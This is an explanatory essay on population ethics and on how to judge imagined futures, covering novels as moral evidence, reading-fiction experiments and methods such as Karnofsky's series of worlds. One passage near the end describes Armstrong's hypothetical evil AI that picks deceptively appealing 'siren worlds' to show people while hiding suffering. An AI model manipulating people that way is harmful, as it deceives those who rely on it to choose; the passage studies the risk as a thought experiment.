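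Michael Huemer, in "In Defence of Repugnance" (2008), gives other reasons to distrust these intuitions. Readers may ask which population they would rather *belong* to, and anyone would choose the one where each life is better. They may also underestimate how tiny benefits add up. Or they may imagine a life barely worth living as miserable, although by definition it contains slightly more good than bad.

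One reply is that people don't need to grasp a huge number to judge that no number would be enough. In 2013, the philosopher Theron Pummer defended the similar judgement that no number of people with mild hangnail pain would be worse than one person suffering two years of torture. He argued that it has decent intuitive support that doesn't depend on imagining very large numbers.

We can also make the numbers smaller. Compare a village of 10 people with a well-being of 80 each, for a total of 800, with a village of 1,000 people with a well-being of 1 each, for a total of 1,000. If a reader still prefers the small village, it isn't because they failed to imagine a trillion people. But Huemer's other explanations still apply, because the reader may be choosing which village to live in or picturing the larger village as miserable.

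Even if we rejected every intuition about large populations, the total view would still need support, and its claim that a trillion small benefits can outweigh a great loss goes just as far beyond experience. Philosophers have proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy every principle that seems obvious, as the research organisation Forethought notes in its summary of *No Easy Eutopia*. At least one of these principles must therefore be false, but the proofs don't show which.

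### When a flawed world seems nearly perfect

The worry so far has mostly been that readers will reject good worlds, but Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that people will approve of a world that achieves only a small part of what was possible. They define one future as more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of the second. Someone who thinks their "Common-sense utopia" is nearly ideal should therefore prefer a guarantee of it to almost any gamble between the best future and extinction.

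Moorhouse and MacAskill share that intuition. According to Forethought's summary, they strongly favour a guaranteed common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of a truly best future and a 90% chance of extinction within a few hundred years. But they conclude that the intuition is mistaken. They add in a footnote that this doesn't mean anyone should take the gamble, since it may be wrong to take such risks on other people's behalf.

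Moorhouse and MacAskill give many examples of flaws that could go unnoticed. People might treat conscious digital beings as property, or misunderstand what makes a life go well. Hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories have similar implications for ordinary lives, because money, health and education usually make a life better according to all three. But they imply very different things about a civilisation that filled space with blissful beings who had no friends and knew nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the theories to mathematical curves that pass through the same few points but differ widely elsewhere. Our intuitions about familiar lives are like those points, so they don't settle which theory is right.

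To show how a single flaw could ruin a future, they suggest that its value might be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. In their example, the scores are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, which sounds good, but the product is only 0.021. If the 0.03 became a 1, the product would rise to about 0.71.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider futures whose factors are independent and equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future has a value of about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others has a value of 0.034, while one in the top 0.1% has a value of about 0.48. On this model, a future better than most can still achieve only about 7% of what was feasible.

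An outcome that is rare among the possibilities can still be likely if people aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aeroplanes are common because engineers design them to fly.

The model's correctness depends largely on whether we should multiply the factors or add them. Multiplying is plausible in some cases, since a world of happy, free clones might lose most of its value if diversity matters a great deal. The paper also gives the example of a person whose life is excellent except for chronic pain or severe depression, and whose well-being may be much closer to average than to the best. But an average life is far from worthless, so the example supports the view that one flaw can do great damage, but not that it can destroy almost all of a future's value.

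Moorhouse and MacAskill offer several explanations for why a common-sense utopia might seem nearly ideal even if it isn't. One resembles hedonic adaptation. We tend to think that life would be almost perfect if we had some particular thing, but once we get it, we notice what else could be better. People who had grown used to the common-sense utopia might see far more room for improvement than we do. But they might never notice some of its flaws. Few people feel that our society is worse because it isn't larger, and people in the future could also engineer their preferences, or their children's, to be satisfied with mediocre circumstances. Their approval would then be no better evidence that their society was good than the contentment of the Epsilons in *Brave New World*, who are conditioned to accept their place.

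A questioner in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online discussion with Moorhouse, objected that the series of essays containing *No Easy Eutopia* assumes the future will be good overall. Moorhouse agreed that the series leaves out negative futures, but said this was to keep the argument focused, not because such futures are very unlikely. The omission affects the model, which multiplies factors between 0 and 1 and so can never give a negative score. A galaxy full of torture would score slightly above zero, when it should count as far worse than an empty one. If aiming for the best future also risks a terrible one, the intuition in favour of a guaranteed common-sense utopia looks more sensible.

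The numbers can also mislead. If value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses well, an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the value possible, because we could affect about 20 billion galaxies. In the same discussion, Moorhouse warned that such fractions can make a future sound barren even though its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed all the good in history so far. The claim that the other galaxies would add 20 billion times as much value is also a judgement about a world far beyond experience. Moorhouse and MacAskill reach it by extending a principle rather than relying on intuition, but the principle may be no more reliable for such a world.

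## Can novels teach moral truths that arguments miss?

Moorhouse and MacAskill judge very large futures by extending a principle, because they don't trust intuition at that scale. Some philosophers think principles leave out a great deal about ordinary life that people can learn from novels. If they are right, a long novel about a future society might be a better guide to that society's value than a summary. But these philosophers disagree about what a novel adds.

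### Perceiving one person

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum takes her main example from Henry James's *The Golden Bowl* (1904). Maggie Verver, an American living in London, and her widowed father, Adam, are so close that they go on spending their days together after both have married. Their neglected spouses, who were once lovers, begin an affair. Maggie finds out. She and her father can save their marriages only by parting from each other, and without accusing anybody, she leads him to offer to take his wife back to America.

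In Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*, Adam pictures his daughter Maggie as a creature floating and shining in a warm sea when they agree to part. Nussbaum argues in a 1985 essay that seeing her this way is itself a moral achievement, and that a paraphrase would lose it. James could have written that Adam recognised Maggie as a grown woman with desires of her own. That would have been true, but a bitter father could recognise the same fact, while Adam's picture of her shows that he is glad for her.

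In *Love's Knowledge*, Nussbaum (1990) argues that ethical understanding involves emotion as well as intellect, and that perceiving particular people has some priority over applying general rules. In Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*, Adam needs more than the rule that parents should let their grown children go if he is to let his daughter Maggie go without leaving her feeling guilty. Nussbaum still sees a role for rules, but thinks people also need practice in noticing what matters in situations the rules don't cover.

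The literary scholar Rohan Maitzen (2006) agrees that novels can contribute to moral philosophy, but she thinks Nussbaum chose the wrong one. She calls the kind of awareness James depicts elitist and morally inert, and prefers George Eliot's *Middlemarch*. Its narrator interrupts an account of a young wife's unhappiness to ask "but why always Dorothea?" and then turns to the feelings of her dry, elderly husband, whom many readers have come to dislike.

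So two careful readers who both think novels can improve moral perception disagree about which novels do so. They can't settle this by relying on the perceptions they got from their favourite books, so they need another standard, such as whether a novel leads its readers to overlook people outside the main characters' circle.

### Attention, new considerations and old concepts

The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch worried more about selfishness than about rules. In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), she describes a mother-in-law who behaves perfectly towards her son's wife but privately thinks her common and noisy. The older woman then suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, decides to look again, and comes to see the younger woman as spontaneous rather than noisy. Her outward behaviour doesn't change, but Murdoch thinks she has made moral progress. Murdoch calls this kind of looking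 "attention", and believes great art encourages it because the artist has looked at something other than himself.

William James looked again at Chautauqua in much the same way when he saw the workman from the train. Someone who dislikes the people in a utopia could also ask whether envy or snobbery is the reason. But a second look can be mistaken too. Murdoch accepts that the mother-in-law might be deceiving herself, and she thinks bad art offers consoling fantasies, which can feel like clear sight to those who enjoy them.

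A person can be free of snobbery and still never have thought about something important. The American philosopher Cora Diamond discusses this in her 1982 essay "Anything but Argument?" An argument starts from considerations its audience already regards as relevant. Charles Dickens described events as they look to a child, and a reader who had never cared about a child's perspective could start to care without accepting any new premise. Diamond denies that emotional manipulation is the only alternative to argument.

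In an earlier essay on eating animals, she discusses a poem by Walter de la Mare that calls a titmouse a "tiny son of life". The poem invites readers to see the bird as a fellow creature, which is different from inferring from its nervous system that it can suffer. But a skilful poet can also make readers feel that a king's blood or a nation's soil is sacred, so readers who notice a new consideration still have to ask whether it deserves any weight.

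The philosopher Noël Carroll thinks that stories usually teach no new moral principles but help people understand and apply the ones they have. One of his examples is *A Raisin in the Sun*, Lorraine Hansberry's 1959 play about a Black family who buy a house in a white neighbourhood. Many white theatregoers already believed that everyone deserves equal treatment, and the play could help them recognise what this required of them.

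Carroll also describes novels as "wheels of virtue", in which several characters have the same quality in different forms or amounts. In E. M. Forster's *Howards End*, some characters have imagination without practical sense and others have practical sense without imagination, so readers can work out how the two should go together. Comparing the characters resembles Hofstadter's test of turning the knobs, except that they also differ in wealth, sex and education, so a reader who prefers one of them may be responding to any of these differences.

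Carroll's claim is the easiest of these to defend because it doesn't require the novelist to know anything about morality that the reader doesn't. For the same reason, it gives novelists the least authority. If somebody had stated the argument about equal treatment in two sentences, the theatregoers would have agreed with it, but it might not have changed them.

### Are the truths trivial?

*On the Cognitive Triviality of Art*, a 1992 article by the philosopher Jerome Stolnitz, concludes that the truths people get from art are few and banal. Stolnitz asked what truth a reader could state after finishing Jane Austen's *Pride and Prejudice*. He suggested "Stubborn pride and ignorant prejudice keep attractive people apart", which nobody needs a novel to discover.

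*Can Fiction Offer Moral Truth Beyond Truisms?* replies that readers reach moral truths by using their imagination and emotions as they read, not by extracting a one-line message. In *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, Elizabeth Bennet believes a charming officer's story about how badly Mr Darcy treated him, and later learns that it was false. Many first-time readers believe it too. They already knew that charm can mislead people, but reading the novel lets them experience this for themselves.

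This is a real observation, unlike the events of the plot, because the reader did make the mistake. But it is weak evidence about how gullible the reader is elsewhere, since Austen chose what to reveal and when, and could have fooled almost anyone.

Another objection is that people who look for truths in novels misunderstand what novels are for. Stroud writes in *Simulation, Subjective Knowledge, and the Cognitive Value of Literary Narrative* that Peter Lamarque and Stein Haugom Olsen think literature is valuable because it lets readers grapple with perennial themes, not because it conveys truths. The philosopher James Harold describes the related view that people who treat a book as a source of learning have stopped treating it as literature.

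Friend (2023) disagrees, arguing that truth and accuracy can add to a work's value *as* literature, because the ways people learn facts from fiction are integral to reading it. But even if Lamarque and Olsen are right about literary value, a reader could still learn from a novel written for another purpose, just as scientists now study past climates using logbooks that sailors kept for navigation. A novel's usefulness for judging a future depends on whether the reader is responding to something relevant, not on what the author intended.

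### Are great readers better people?

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, attacked Nussbaum's view in his 1997 essay "Against Ethical Criticism". He saw no sign that literature professors were kinder than other people, and pointed out that Germany had been among the most cultured nations in Europe before it turned to Hitler. He also accused Nussbaum of choosing novels that suited opinions she already held.

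Nussbaum replied that she had made claims only for certain novels and had never said that reading them was enough to make someone good. The reply is fair, since a person can see what kindness requires and not do it. Posner's examples also can't show how the same professors would have behaved if they had read nothing. But the more cases Nussbaum excludes, the harder it is to say what evidence would count against her.

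His complaint about selection is more serious. Nussbaum concedes, in a passage that Katharina Hanel and Ludger Jansen quote, that "Many of the stories we tell one another encourage the refusal of compassion". She therefore has to decide which novels are good guides, and she can't base that decision on novels in general. Nussbaum and her readers may well have good reasons for valuing compassion, but then some of the moral guidance she credits to James comes from those reasons.

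The philosopher Gregory Currie objects that readers can feel they have learned from fiction without any check on whether they have. Suppose someone finishes a novel about a jealous husband feeling that they now understand jealousy. A perceptive novelist could have produced that feeling, but so could a confident novelist who was wrong. If both would produce it equally often, the feeling isn't evidence that the novelist was right. In the experiments by Marsh and colleagues, people who had picked up false facts from stories even came to think they had known them before reading.

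Other readers may provide a check on what a novel seems to teach. The critic Wayne Booth coined the word "coduction" for the way people judge a book by comparing it with books they know and then comparing their reaction with other people's. For example, a reader who has lived with a jealous partner may tell the others that the novelist got jealousy wrong. This works only if one of the readers has the relevant experience.

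### Experiments on reading other minds

Psychologists have tested whether reading fiction improves *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind* (Kidd and Castano, 2013) reported five experiments. In the first, 86 people each read a short piece of literary fiction or nonfiction and then took several tests. One of these, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, consists of 36 photographs of people's eyes, and participants choose which of four words describes what each person is feeling. Those who had read literary fiction did better than those who had read nonfiction.

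The other four experiments compared literary fiction with popular fiction, and the largest had 356 participants (CultureCase, 2014). Literary fiction again did better. Its advantage, calculated from the statistics, was roughly half a standard deviation in the three smaller experiments and a third of one in the largest, which is large for a few pages of reading.

In *The Effect of Reading a Short Passage of Literary Fiction*, van Kuijk, Verkoeijen and colleagues judged Kidd and Castano's evidence to be weak because most of the results were close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. When an effect is real, repeated experiments should produce some results far beyond that threshold.

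Most attempts to repeat the finding have failed. Panero and colleagues (2016), in *Does reading a single passage of literary fiction really improve theory of mind?*, assigned 792 people to literary fiction, popular fiction, nonfiction or no reading, and found no significant advantage for literary fiction over the other three. *Does a single session of reading literary fiction prime enhanced mentalising performance?* reports four more experiments, with 1,006 participants in total and the same result. Kidd and Castano's experiment also failed to replicate when Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments with samples that averaged about five times the size of the originals.

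FORRT's *Reading Literary Fiction Improves Theory of Mind*, an entry in a database of replications, lists six attempts, of which four failed, one was mixed and one succeeded. The success was an experiment by van Kuijk and colleagues with 393 participants. The same team had already published the same data in a Dutch journal, using different rules for excluding participants, and had found no effect. FORRT counts that paper as one of the failures. The successful result is not secure, because it depends on which exclusion rules are used.

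Pooled experiments suggest that reading fiction has a small cognitive benefit. Dodell-Feder and Tamir (2018), in *Fiction reading has a small positive impact on social cognition*, pooled 14 experiments and found an average benefit of 0.15 standard deviations. Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Effects and Correlates of Reading Fiction*, pooled 70 experiments with about 11,000 participants and found an average of 0.14. At that size, a randomly chosen fiction reader would outscore a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if reading fiction had no effect.

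Wimmer and colleagues also pooled 114 studies of whether people who have read more fiction over their lives score better on various tests. The table gives both sets of results, with an asterisk beside any figure that could easily be due to chance.

| Outcome | Benefit from a reading task, in standard deviations | Correlation with lifetime fiction reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Empathy | 0.16 | 0.11 |
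| Working out mental states | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Judgements about other social groups | 0.14* | 0.10 |
| Moral thinking | 0.08* | 0.08* |
| Verbal ability | Not tested | 0.43 |

Even these small benefits may be overestimated. The average effect was 0.18 in published experiments but only 0.04 in unpublished ones, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect. Longer reading tasks did not have larger effects, which suggests that reading may briefly prompt people to think about minds without teaching them much. The correlations don't show whether reading fiction makes people more perceptive or perceptive people enjoy fiction.

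The newest review, *Empathy and perspective-taking in literary fiction* (Chang, 2026), reports a larger average of 0.23. But it covers only 12 studies and mixes literary fiction with texts written to encourage kindness, so it doesn't outweigh the review of 70 experiments.

These experiments aren't a fair test of Nussbaum's view, since she never claimed that reading a few thousand words would improve anyone's score on a test that uses photographs of eyes. Wimmer and colleagues themselves say that such short tasks can't rigorously test whether fiction changes people. But the experiments do mean that we can't justify trusting novels by saying science has shown they make readers more understanding.

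Skill at reading minds is also not moral knowledge. In *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the torturer O'Brien understands Winston Smith better than anyone else, and uses Winston's terror of rats to break him. A more perceptive reader might judge better whether people in an imagined city would be happy, and still have no idea how much happiness matters compared with freedom.

### Portraits of places nobody has seen

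Readers of *The Golden Bowl* can draw on experience of their own parents to ask whether Adam behaves as a loving father might. Nobody can compare a novel set in 2300 with life in 2300, so the defences of literature apply better to some parts of such a novel than to others. A reader can judge whether its heroine's jealousy of her sister is convincing, but if she has shared her sister's memories since birth, no reader or book group has the experience to check what the novelist says about it.

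Ursula K. Le Guin avoided the problem by denying that her fiction was about the future. In her 1976 introduction to *The Left Hand of Darkness*, she wrote, "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive." The novel is set on a planet called Gethen, where people are neither male nor female for most of each month and can become either for a few days. Le Guin says she was describing something about people as they already are, not predicting that humans would become like this or recommending it.

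On this view, readers can check the novel against their own lives. When they read that the king of a Gethenian country is pregnant, they may notice how much they had assumed about him. They then learn something about their own habits of thought, whether or not a place like Gethen could exist.

Readers can't learn from *The Left Hand of Darkness* what a world without fixed sexes would be like. The Gethenians have never had a large war, and an investigator in the story wonders whether this is because of their biology or because their planet is so cold that staying alive takes all their energy. Neither she nor the reader can tell, because Le Guin invented the biology, the cold and the peace.

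Le Guin also explains why stories that extend a present trend are so often gloomy. She compares their authors to scientists who feed mice huge doses of a food additive to find out what small doses do to people, and who nearly always find cancer. She thinks almost anything becomes depressing when taken to its logical extreme. If so, a dreadful fictional future is weak evidence against the trend behind it, because a harmless trend taken that far would look dreadful too.

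Le Guin's claim doesn't fit every author. Bellamy meant *Looking Backward* partly as a forecast and defended it as one. A novelist can also describe the present badly. Le Guin says that novelists can tell us only what they have seen and heard, which is close to Morris's view that a utopia expresses its author's temperament.

The critic Darko Suvin gave a more general account of how such fiction can be about the present. *SF and The Left Hand of Darkness* (Suvin, 1973) defines science fiction as literature set in a radically different time or place, or with radically different characters. Elsewhere he called its effect "cognitive estrangement". The story makes familiar things look strange by placing them in a world that readers can reason about, unlike that of a fairy tale. Thomas More had already used the technique in *Utopia* (1516), where the Utopians make chamber pots and slaves' chains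 out of gold, and their children laugh at foreign ambassadors who wear it. A reader may realise that people esteem gold largely because of custom.

Estrangement can show that an arrangement is not inevitable without showing that it is bad. An author could make vaccination look sinister by describing a people who prick their babies with pieces of a disease while the parents hold them down. Readers who had never questioned the practice would learn that they could, but they would need medical evidence to find out whether vaccination is a good idea.

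Fredric Jameson, an American Marxist critic, thought that the most useful thing about utopias was their failure. In a 1982 essay, he argued that science fiction's deepest vocation is to make us aware of our inability to imagine utopia. Writers build imaginary societies from what their own society has given them, so the points where their invention fails show their society's limits. Jameson (1975) observes in *World Reduction in Le Guin* that even the invented world of Gethen irresistibly reminds readers of the real one. Similarly, Bellamy could imagine a Boston that had abolished money, but he still put its women into a separate workforce with lighter jobs and shorter hours.

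Jameson's view gives us some reason not to take unappealing utopias at face value, because readers may be reacting to what the author failed to imagine. But his thesis is hard to test. An unappealing utopia seems to confirm that we can't imagine a good society, and a critic could say that an appealing one only reflects the wishes of its time. If Jameson is right, the same limits also apply to readers, who would have as much trouble recognising a eutopia as Bellamy had describing one.

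### Twenty-five people in a million

A novelist can draw attention to a moral consideration, but how much attention it gets depends on the plot rather than on its importance. Four hundred pages about a man who can't choose his job may leave readers sure that being able to choose matters. But readers won't learn from those pages how much it matters compared with curing diseases, which his society has done and the author may have covered in a sentence.

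In Dickens's *Hard Times*, which Nussbaum also discusses, a schoolteacher tells his class to imagine a town of a million people where only twenty-five starve to death in the streets each year. He asks a girl named Sissy Jupe what she thinks of that proportion. She answers that it must be just as hard on those who starve, whether the others are a million or a million million, and the teacher marks her wrong.

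Nussbaum takes Sissy's side, and Sissy has noticed something that the teacher's percentage leaves out and that is easy to forget when comparing populations of billions or trillions. Yet her remark is equally true of a town where 250 people starve instead of twenty-five, and Dickens could have written an equally moving chapter about one victim in either town. Anyone choosing between the two towns also needs the numbers. But an official who had never considered Sissy's point might call twenty-five deaths in a million a success and stop trying to feed the hungry.

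## How can stories and cases be designed to give better evidence?

A writer can design a description of a future to test whether that future would be good. Several people have proposed ways to do this, each addressing a particular fault in ordinary utopias. There is little direct evidence about how well these methods work, although psychologists have tested a few related exercises.

### A series of worlds

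When a reader dislikes a whole utopia, it is hard to tell which feature is responsible. In *Visualizing Utopia*, Karnofsky addresses this by describing a series of worlds, from one almost identical to ours to one that preserves nothing of it.

1. Everything is exactly as it is now, except that cancer doesn't exist. Readers can go on to remove other things they consider clearly bad, such as hunger, racism and violence.
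2. Nobody has to work for food or medical care, and people make far more ambitious art. To hear one "song", the listener lives through fifty years of a fictional person's life, including a marriage that slowly fails, then walks into a bar where a band is playing exactly the right tune. People still own property, compete for fans, get jealous and fail at things they care about.
3. Life is much like this, but through meditation and similar practices nearly everyone has become calmer. Failure hurts less, and people envy each other less.
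4. Everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time.

Karnofsky expects most readers to find each of these worlds either too timid or too radical, but he hopes each reader can find some point along the series that they would want.

The third world differs from the second mainly in that people stay calm when things go badly, so a reader who likes the second but not the third can conclude that they object to this calm or to how people achieved it. This is Hofstadter's knob-turning applied to a whole society. But the step from the first world to the second changes work, medicine and entertainment together, so a reader who likes the first but not the second needs intermediate worlds to find out why.

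Presenting the worlds as a series could also influence the answer. A world may seem acceptable only because it is close to the previous one, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of cases affects even philosophers' judgements. Readers can check for this by going through the series backwards. For example, someone who rejects the third world could imagine having always lived there and ask whether they would want to bring the jealousy back.

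Karnofsky finds a fifth world more satisfying than the other four. In it, people start in a waiting room with a door to each of those four. They choose a door and a rule for reconsidering, such as forgetting the waiting room but returning to it after ten years. Anyone can design a new world and add a door. But readers may like this world just because choice sounds reassuring. Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun*, a list of advice for writing about utopias, warns that extra options can comfort an outside reader without being much fun to live with.

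Karnofsky gives no ratings for these five worlds, but he found in his survey that people agree more readily about single improvements than about whole utopias. That is a reason for stories and cases to change one thing at a time.

### Extending life's best moments

A series that starts from the present may stay too close to it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith worries that *concrete* utopias, which describe life in specific and often human-scale terms, are too small and familiar. He borrows an example from Bostrom, who imagines great apes deciding whether to evolve into humans and listing plenty of bananas as an advantage. The apes would have been right about that advantage but missed nearly all the others.

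*Sublime* utopias emphasise how far a very good future would exceed our understanding. They avoid the apes' mistake, but they can become so vague that nobody cares about them. "Eternal union with God" may mean very little to someone who looks forward to seeing their family again in heaven.

Carlsmith's solution is to start from the best moments people have had and imagine going much further in the same direction. Someone might remember a few minutes of love or beauty when they felt far more awake than usual. Carlsmith thinks such moments basically prove that life can be at least that good. He also thinks the limits are much higher, since a human brain runs on only about 20 watts and small changes in its chemistry greatly change how life feels.

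These moments really happened, unlike the happiness of Bellamy's Bostonians. But they are weaker evidence that such a feeling could last, because it may have depended on contrast, as Orwell thought the Cratchits' happiness did. Carlsmith admits that people find it hard to remember what their best moments were like. He also suggests that if his argument fails, it will probably be because humans can't value anything much deeper or more intense than what they already have.

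The greatest risk is extending the wrong part of the experience. Suppose someone's best moment was holding their newborn daughter. They may imagine a life of ever greater pleasure in something like Nozick's machine if they extend the joy, but a life of deeper relationships if they extend the love. The original moment contained both, so they can't learn from it which to extend. Moorhouse and MacAskill's curves, which agree about familiar lives and differ widely elsewhere, illustrate the same problem.

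### An ordinary Tuesday

Many utopias appeal most at the moment of arrival. An exhausted peasant would be delighted to hear about the heaven of rest and golden streets that Orwell mentioned, but *31 Laws of Fun* points out that he might not be having much fun there two months later. Yudkowsky therefore advises writers to picture a typical day for someone who has been adapting to the utopia for a while.

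This could help with Morris's worry about retirement at forty-five, for example. An author could describe a sixty-year-old on an ordinary Tuesday, fifteen years after he retired, rather than a man who stops work tomorrow. The description could include whom he has lunch with and what he is annoyed about.

Psychologists have tested similar exercises. In a 2000 study, Timothy Wilson and colleagues found that college football fans predicted that a game would affect their happiness less if they had first thought about what else they would be doing in the following days. In 2005, Peter Ubel and colleagues reported that healthy people expected a better quality of life with a disability after thinking about how people adapt emotionally to bad events. Thinking about the parts of life that the disability would not affect did not have the same effect. So an author may need to describe how the residents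 adjusted, as well as how they spend the day.

These exercises corrected an error that psychologists had already measured. They could also mislead someone imagining a new society, because people adapt poorly to some things, such as chronic pain. An author who describes residents happily adjusting to constant noise has assumed, without showing, that people can adapt to it.

### A world that offends its author

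A writer who favours small government can write a utopia without regulations or a dystopia full of them, and will feel vindicated by either. *31 Laws of Fun* therefore recommends an exercise Yudkowsky had tried himself, which is to invent an arguably better world that would at first shock its author. He adds that writers whose ideals change as a result are doing the exercise properly.

Some evidence supports a related method. In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston asked people with strong views about the death penalty to evaluate research on it. People became less biased when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite, but not when simply told to be fair.

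Inventing an offensive utopia may similarly make an author less sure of an opinion. But it can't show that the new opinion is better, since ideals can also change for the worse. Readers of Yudkowsky's list raised this problem about Benjamin Franklin's imagined visit to our time. One asked how we know that the world has improved, since Franklin's moral thinking might have been more rational than ours. Another answered that most of what would horrify Franklin is either really bad, like nuclear bombs, or the end of a taboo that got in the way of deeper values he shared with us. A third replied that people who held those taboos probably counted them among their deepest values.

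### Many authors and many readers

Richard Ngo, who writes about AI and the future, lists dozens of possible improvements to individual lives, relationships and humanity as a whole instead of describing a single utopia. His examples include an end to loneliness, friendships that last for centuries, and new kinds of happiness. He thinks people who write about future technology concentrate too much on individuals, when most people say their relationships make life meaningful.

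For each change on his main list, Ngo thinks there are straightforward reasons to prefer it both to the present and to a change in the opposite direction. This comparison resembles the reversal test. He puts changes he can't settle this way on a separate list. For example, he can imagine a good future with very few secrets, but also one in which people completely control what others know about them.

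A reader can reject one item on Ngo's list without rejecting the rest, so one bad detail weakens the whole less than it would in a novel. But a list can't show whether the improvements are compatible. Ngo worries that greater wealth makes people more individualistic and gives them more time to compete for status. If so, some of his improvements could undermine others.

In 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, invited people to describe the world in 2045 for its *Worldbuilding Competition*. Under the rules, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most intellectual work, had existed for at least five years. There had been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the world could not be dystopian. Entrants also had to supply a timeline with at least two events for every year from 2022. The timeline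 addresses a common fault in utopias, that the author never explains how people got there.

Entries to FLI's Worldbuilding Contest had to be plausible and aspirational but did not have to describe the most probable future, according to *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*. They also included stories about a day in the life of somebody in the world they described, according to *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) by CSER, a Cambridge research centre whose researchers helped write the entry that won second prize.

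Wagner, in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, reports that the contest drew about 150 entries, of which twenty became finalists. In one finalist's world, citizens chosen by lot run the government and AI lets people talk to animals. A Kenyan team imagined "digital nations" replacing today's political divisions. In a third world, people keep AGI at a distance from practical affairs while narrower AI transforms everything.

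This variety helps correct for the temperament of any one author. Joint authorship may help too. Seven academics wrote the Cambridge entry, and the Future of Life Institute credits this with giving their world a realistic messiness. But 150 hopeful futures are no evidence that the future will be good, because the rules allowed only hopeful ones. One contestant told the institute that their own story was "extremely contrived" in having AGI arrive so fast and people handle it well enough to survive.

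The organisers invited feedback on the finalists. In *Imagine A World*, the Future of Life Institute's podcast about the eight winning entries, they also encouraged listeners to ask whether they would want to live in each world. The answers could show which futures people like, but not whether people like good futures more often than bad ones. To test that, researchers could take real towns, some where residents report good lives and some where they don't, and have strangers rate descriptions that present the towns as imaginary. If the strangers disliked the good towns almost as often as the bad ones, readers' dislike of an invented town would be only weak evidence that it was a bad place to live.

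### When people select a world for its appeal

The world that most impresses a contest's judges may not be the best one to live in. As an extreme case, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines an evil AI that can do harm only by choosing which possible worlds to show people. It would pick a *siren world*, which seems irresistible but hides terrible suffering where nobody would think to look.

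The argument doesn't depend on the AI. If siren worlds are possible, anyone who searched through all possible worlds for the most appealing ones would find them. The search would also turn up *marketing worlds*, which may not hide anything but sacrifice everything else to please the viewer. For example, their inhabitants might spend all day proclaiming their happiness in case someone is watching, which people who are really happy don't do.

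Suppose a viewer scores a million possible worlds from 0 to 10 for appeal. Ten thousand are good, ten are siren worlds, and the rest are bad but not deceptive. The viewer then considers only worlds that reach a certain score.

| Minimum score | Good worlds | Ordinary bad worlds | Siren worlds | Share that are good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10,000 | 989,990 | 10 | 1% |
| 6 | 8,000 | 99,000 | 10 | 7% |
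| 8 | 2,000 | 500 | 10 | 80% |
| 9.9 | 2 | 0 | 10 | 17% |

Beyond a certain point, raising the minimum appeal score makes appeal weaker evidence that a world is good. A minimum of 8 helps because it removes nearly all the ordinary bad worlds, but 9.9 also removes nearly all the good ones, since few happen to suit a viewer's taste so perfectly, and leaves mostly siren worlds.

Armstrong therefore recommends a less thorough search. In the example, someone who takes the first world they find with a score of at least 8 has an 80% chance of getting a good one. Armstrong also suggests considering only worlds that could result from real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million possible worlds. He thinks siren worlds are actually far rarer than in the example, so a set of that size would probably include none, provided that nobody designed the options to appeal.

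One critic replied that appeal might be unrelated to quality among the most appealing worlds. The top world would then be no worse, on average, than a random acceptable one. The critic is right, and the fall to 17% in the example depends on the further assumption that some worlds score highly because they deceive the viewer or sacrifice quality for appeal.

That assumption is often reasonable for fiction and politics. Novelists revise their work to please readers, publishers choose among thousands of manuscripts, and political movements have an incentive to leave out the drawbacks of their plans. A reader's approval of an unfamiliar world is therefore better evidence if the reader came across it by chance than if it was selected from thousands for its appeal. Likewise, horror at a dystopia is weaker evidence if the dystopia became famous for being horrible.

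As a precaution, a writer can ask an opponent of the imagined society to describe its worst ordinary day. Huxley did something similar on his own when he placed drugs and conditioning in a repellent society in *Brave New World* and in an attractive one in *Island*.

### Choosing a place to decide from

Even with these methods, people today would be judging a finished society. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), William MacAskill proposes aiming instead for an intermediate stage, which he calls *viatopia*, from which later people could judge better. A society at that stage would be on course for a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knew what that future would be. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life can still see that a good education keeps options open.

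MacAskill writes about the arrival of superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain. He expects any utopia we design now to look abhorrent to our more enlightened descendants, just as many old utopias look bad to us. He also rejects *protopianism*, which he describes as solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks superintelligence will bring many huge problems at once, and people will need a way to choose, for example, between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser first.

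His provisional account of viatopia starts with things that would be useful whatever a society's goals, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds conditions that would help people choose well: keeping many futures open, reflecting on their values, and organising their debates so that better arguments win over time. Readers can judge much of this without imagining what life would feel like in a distant future.

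Karnofsky is more sympathetic to change in small steps, and thinks it is entirely reasonable to resist a very different world that nobody has approached gradually. For example, many people now treat sex about as casually as Huxley's characters do, but people who want monogamy can still have it. Gradual change lets some people stop while others continue. But people can also get used to losses along the way, so their approval at the end is not clear evidence that each step was an improvement.

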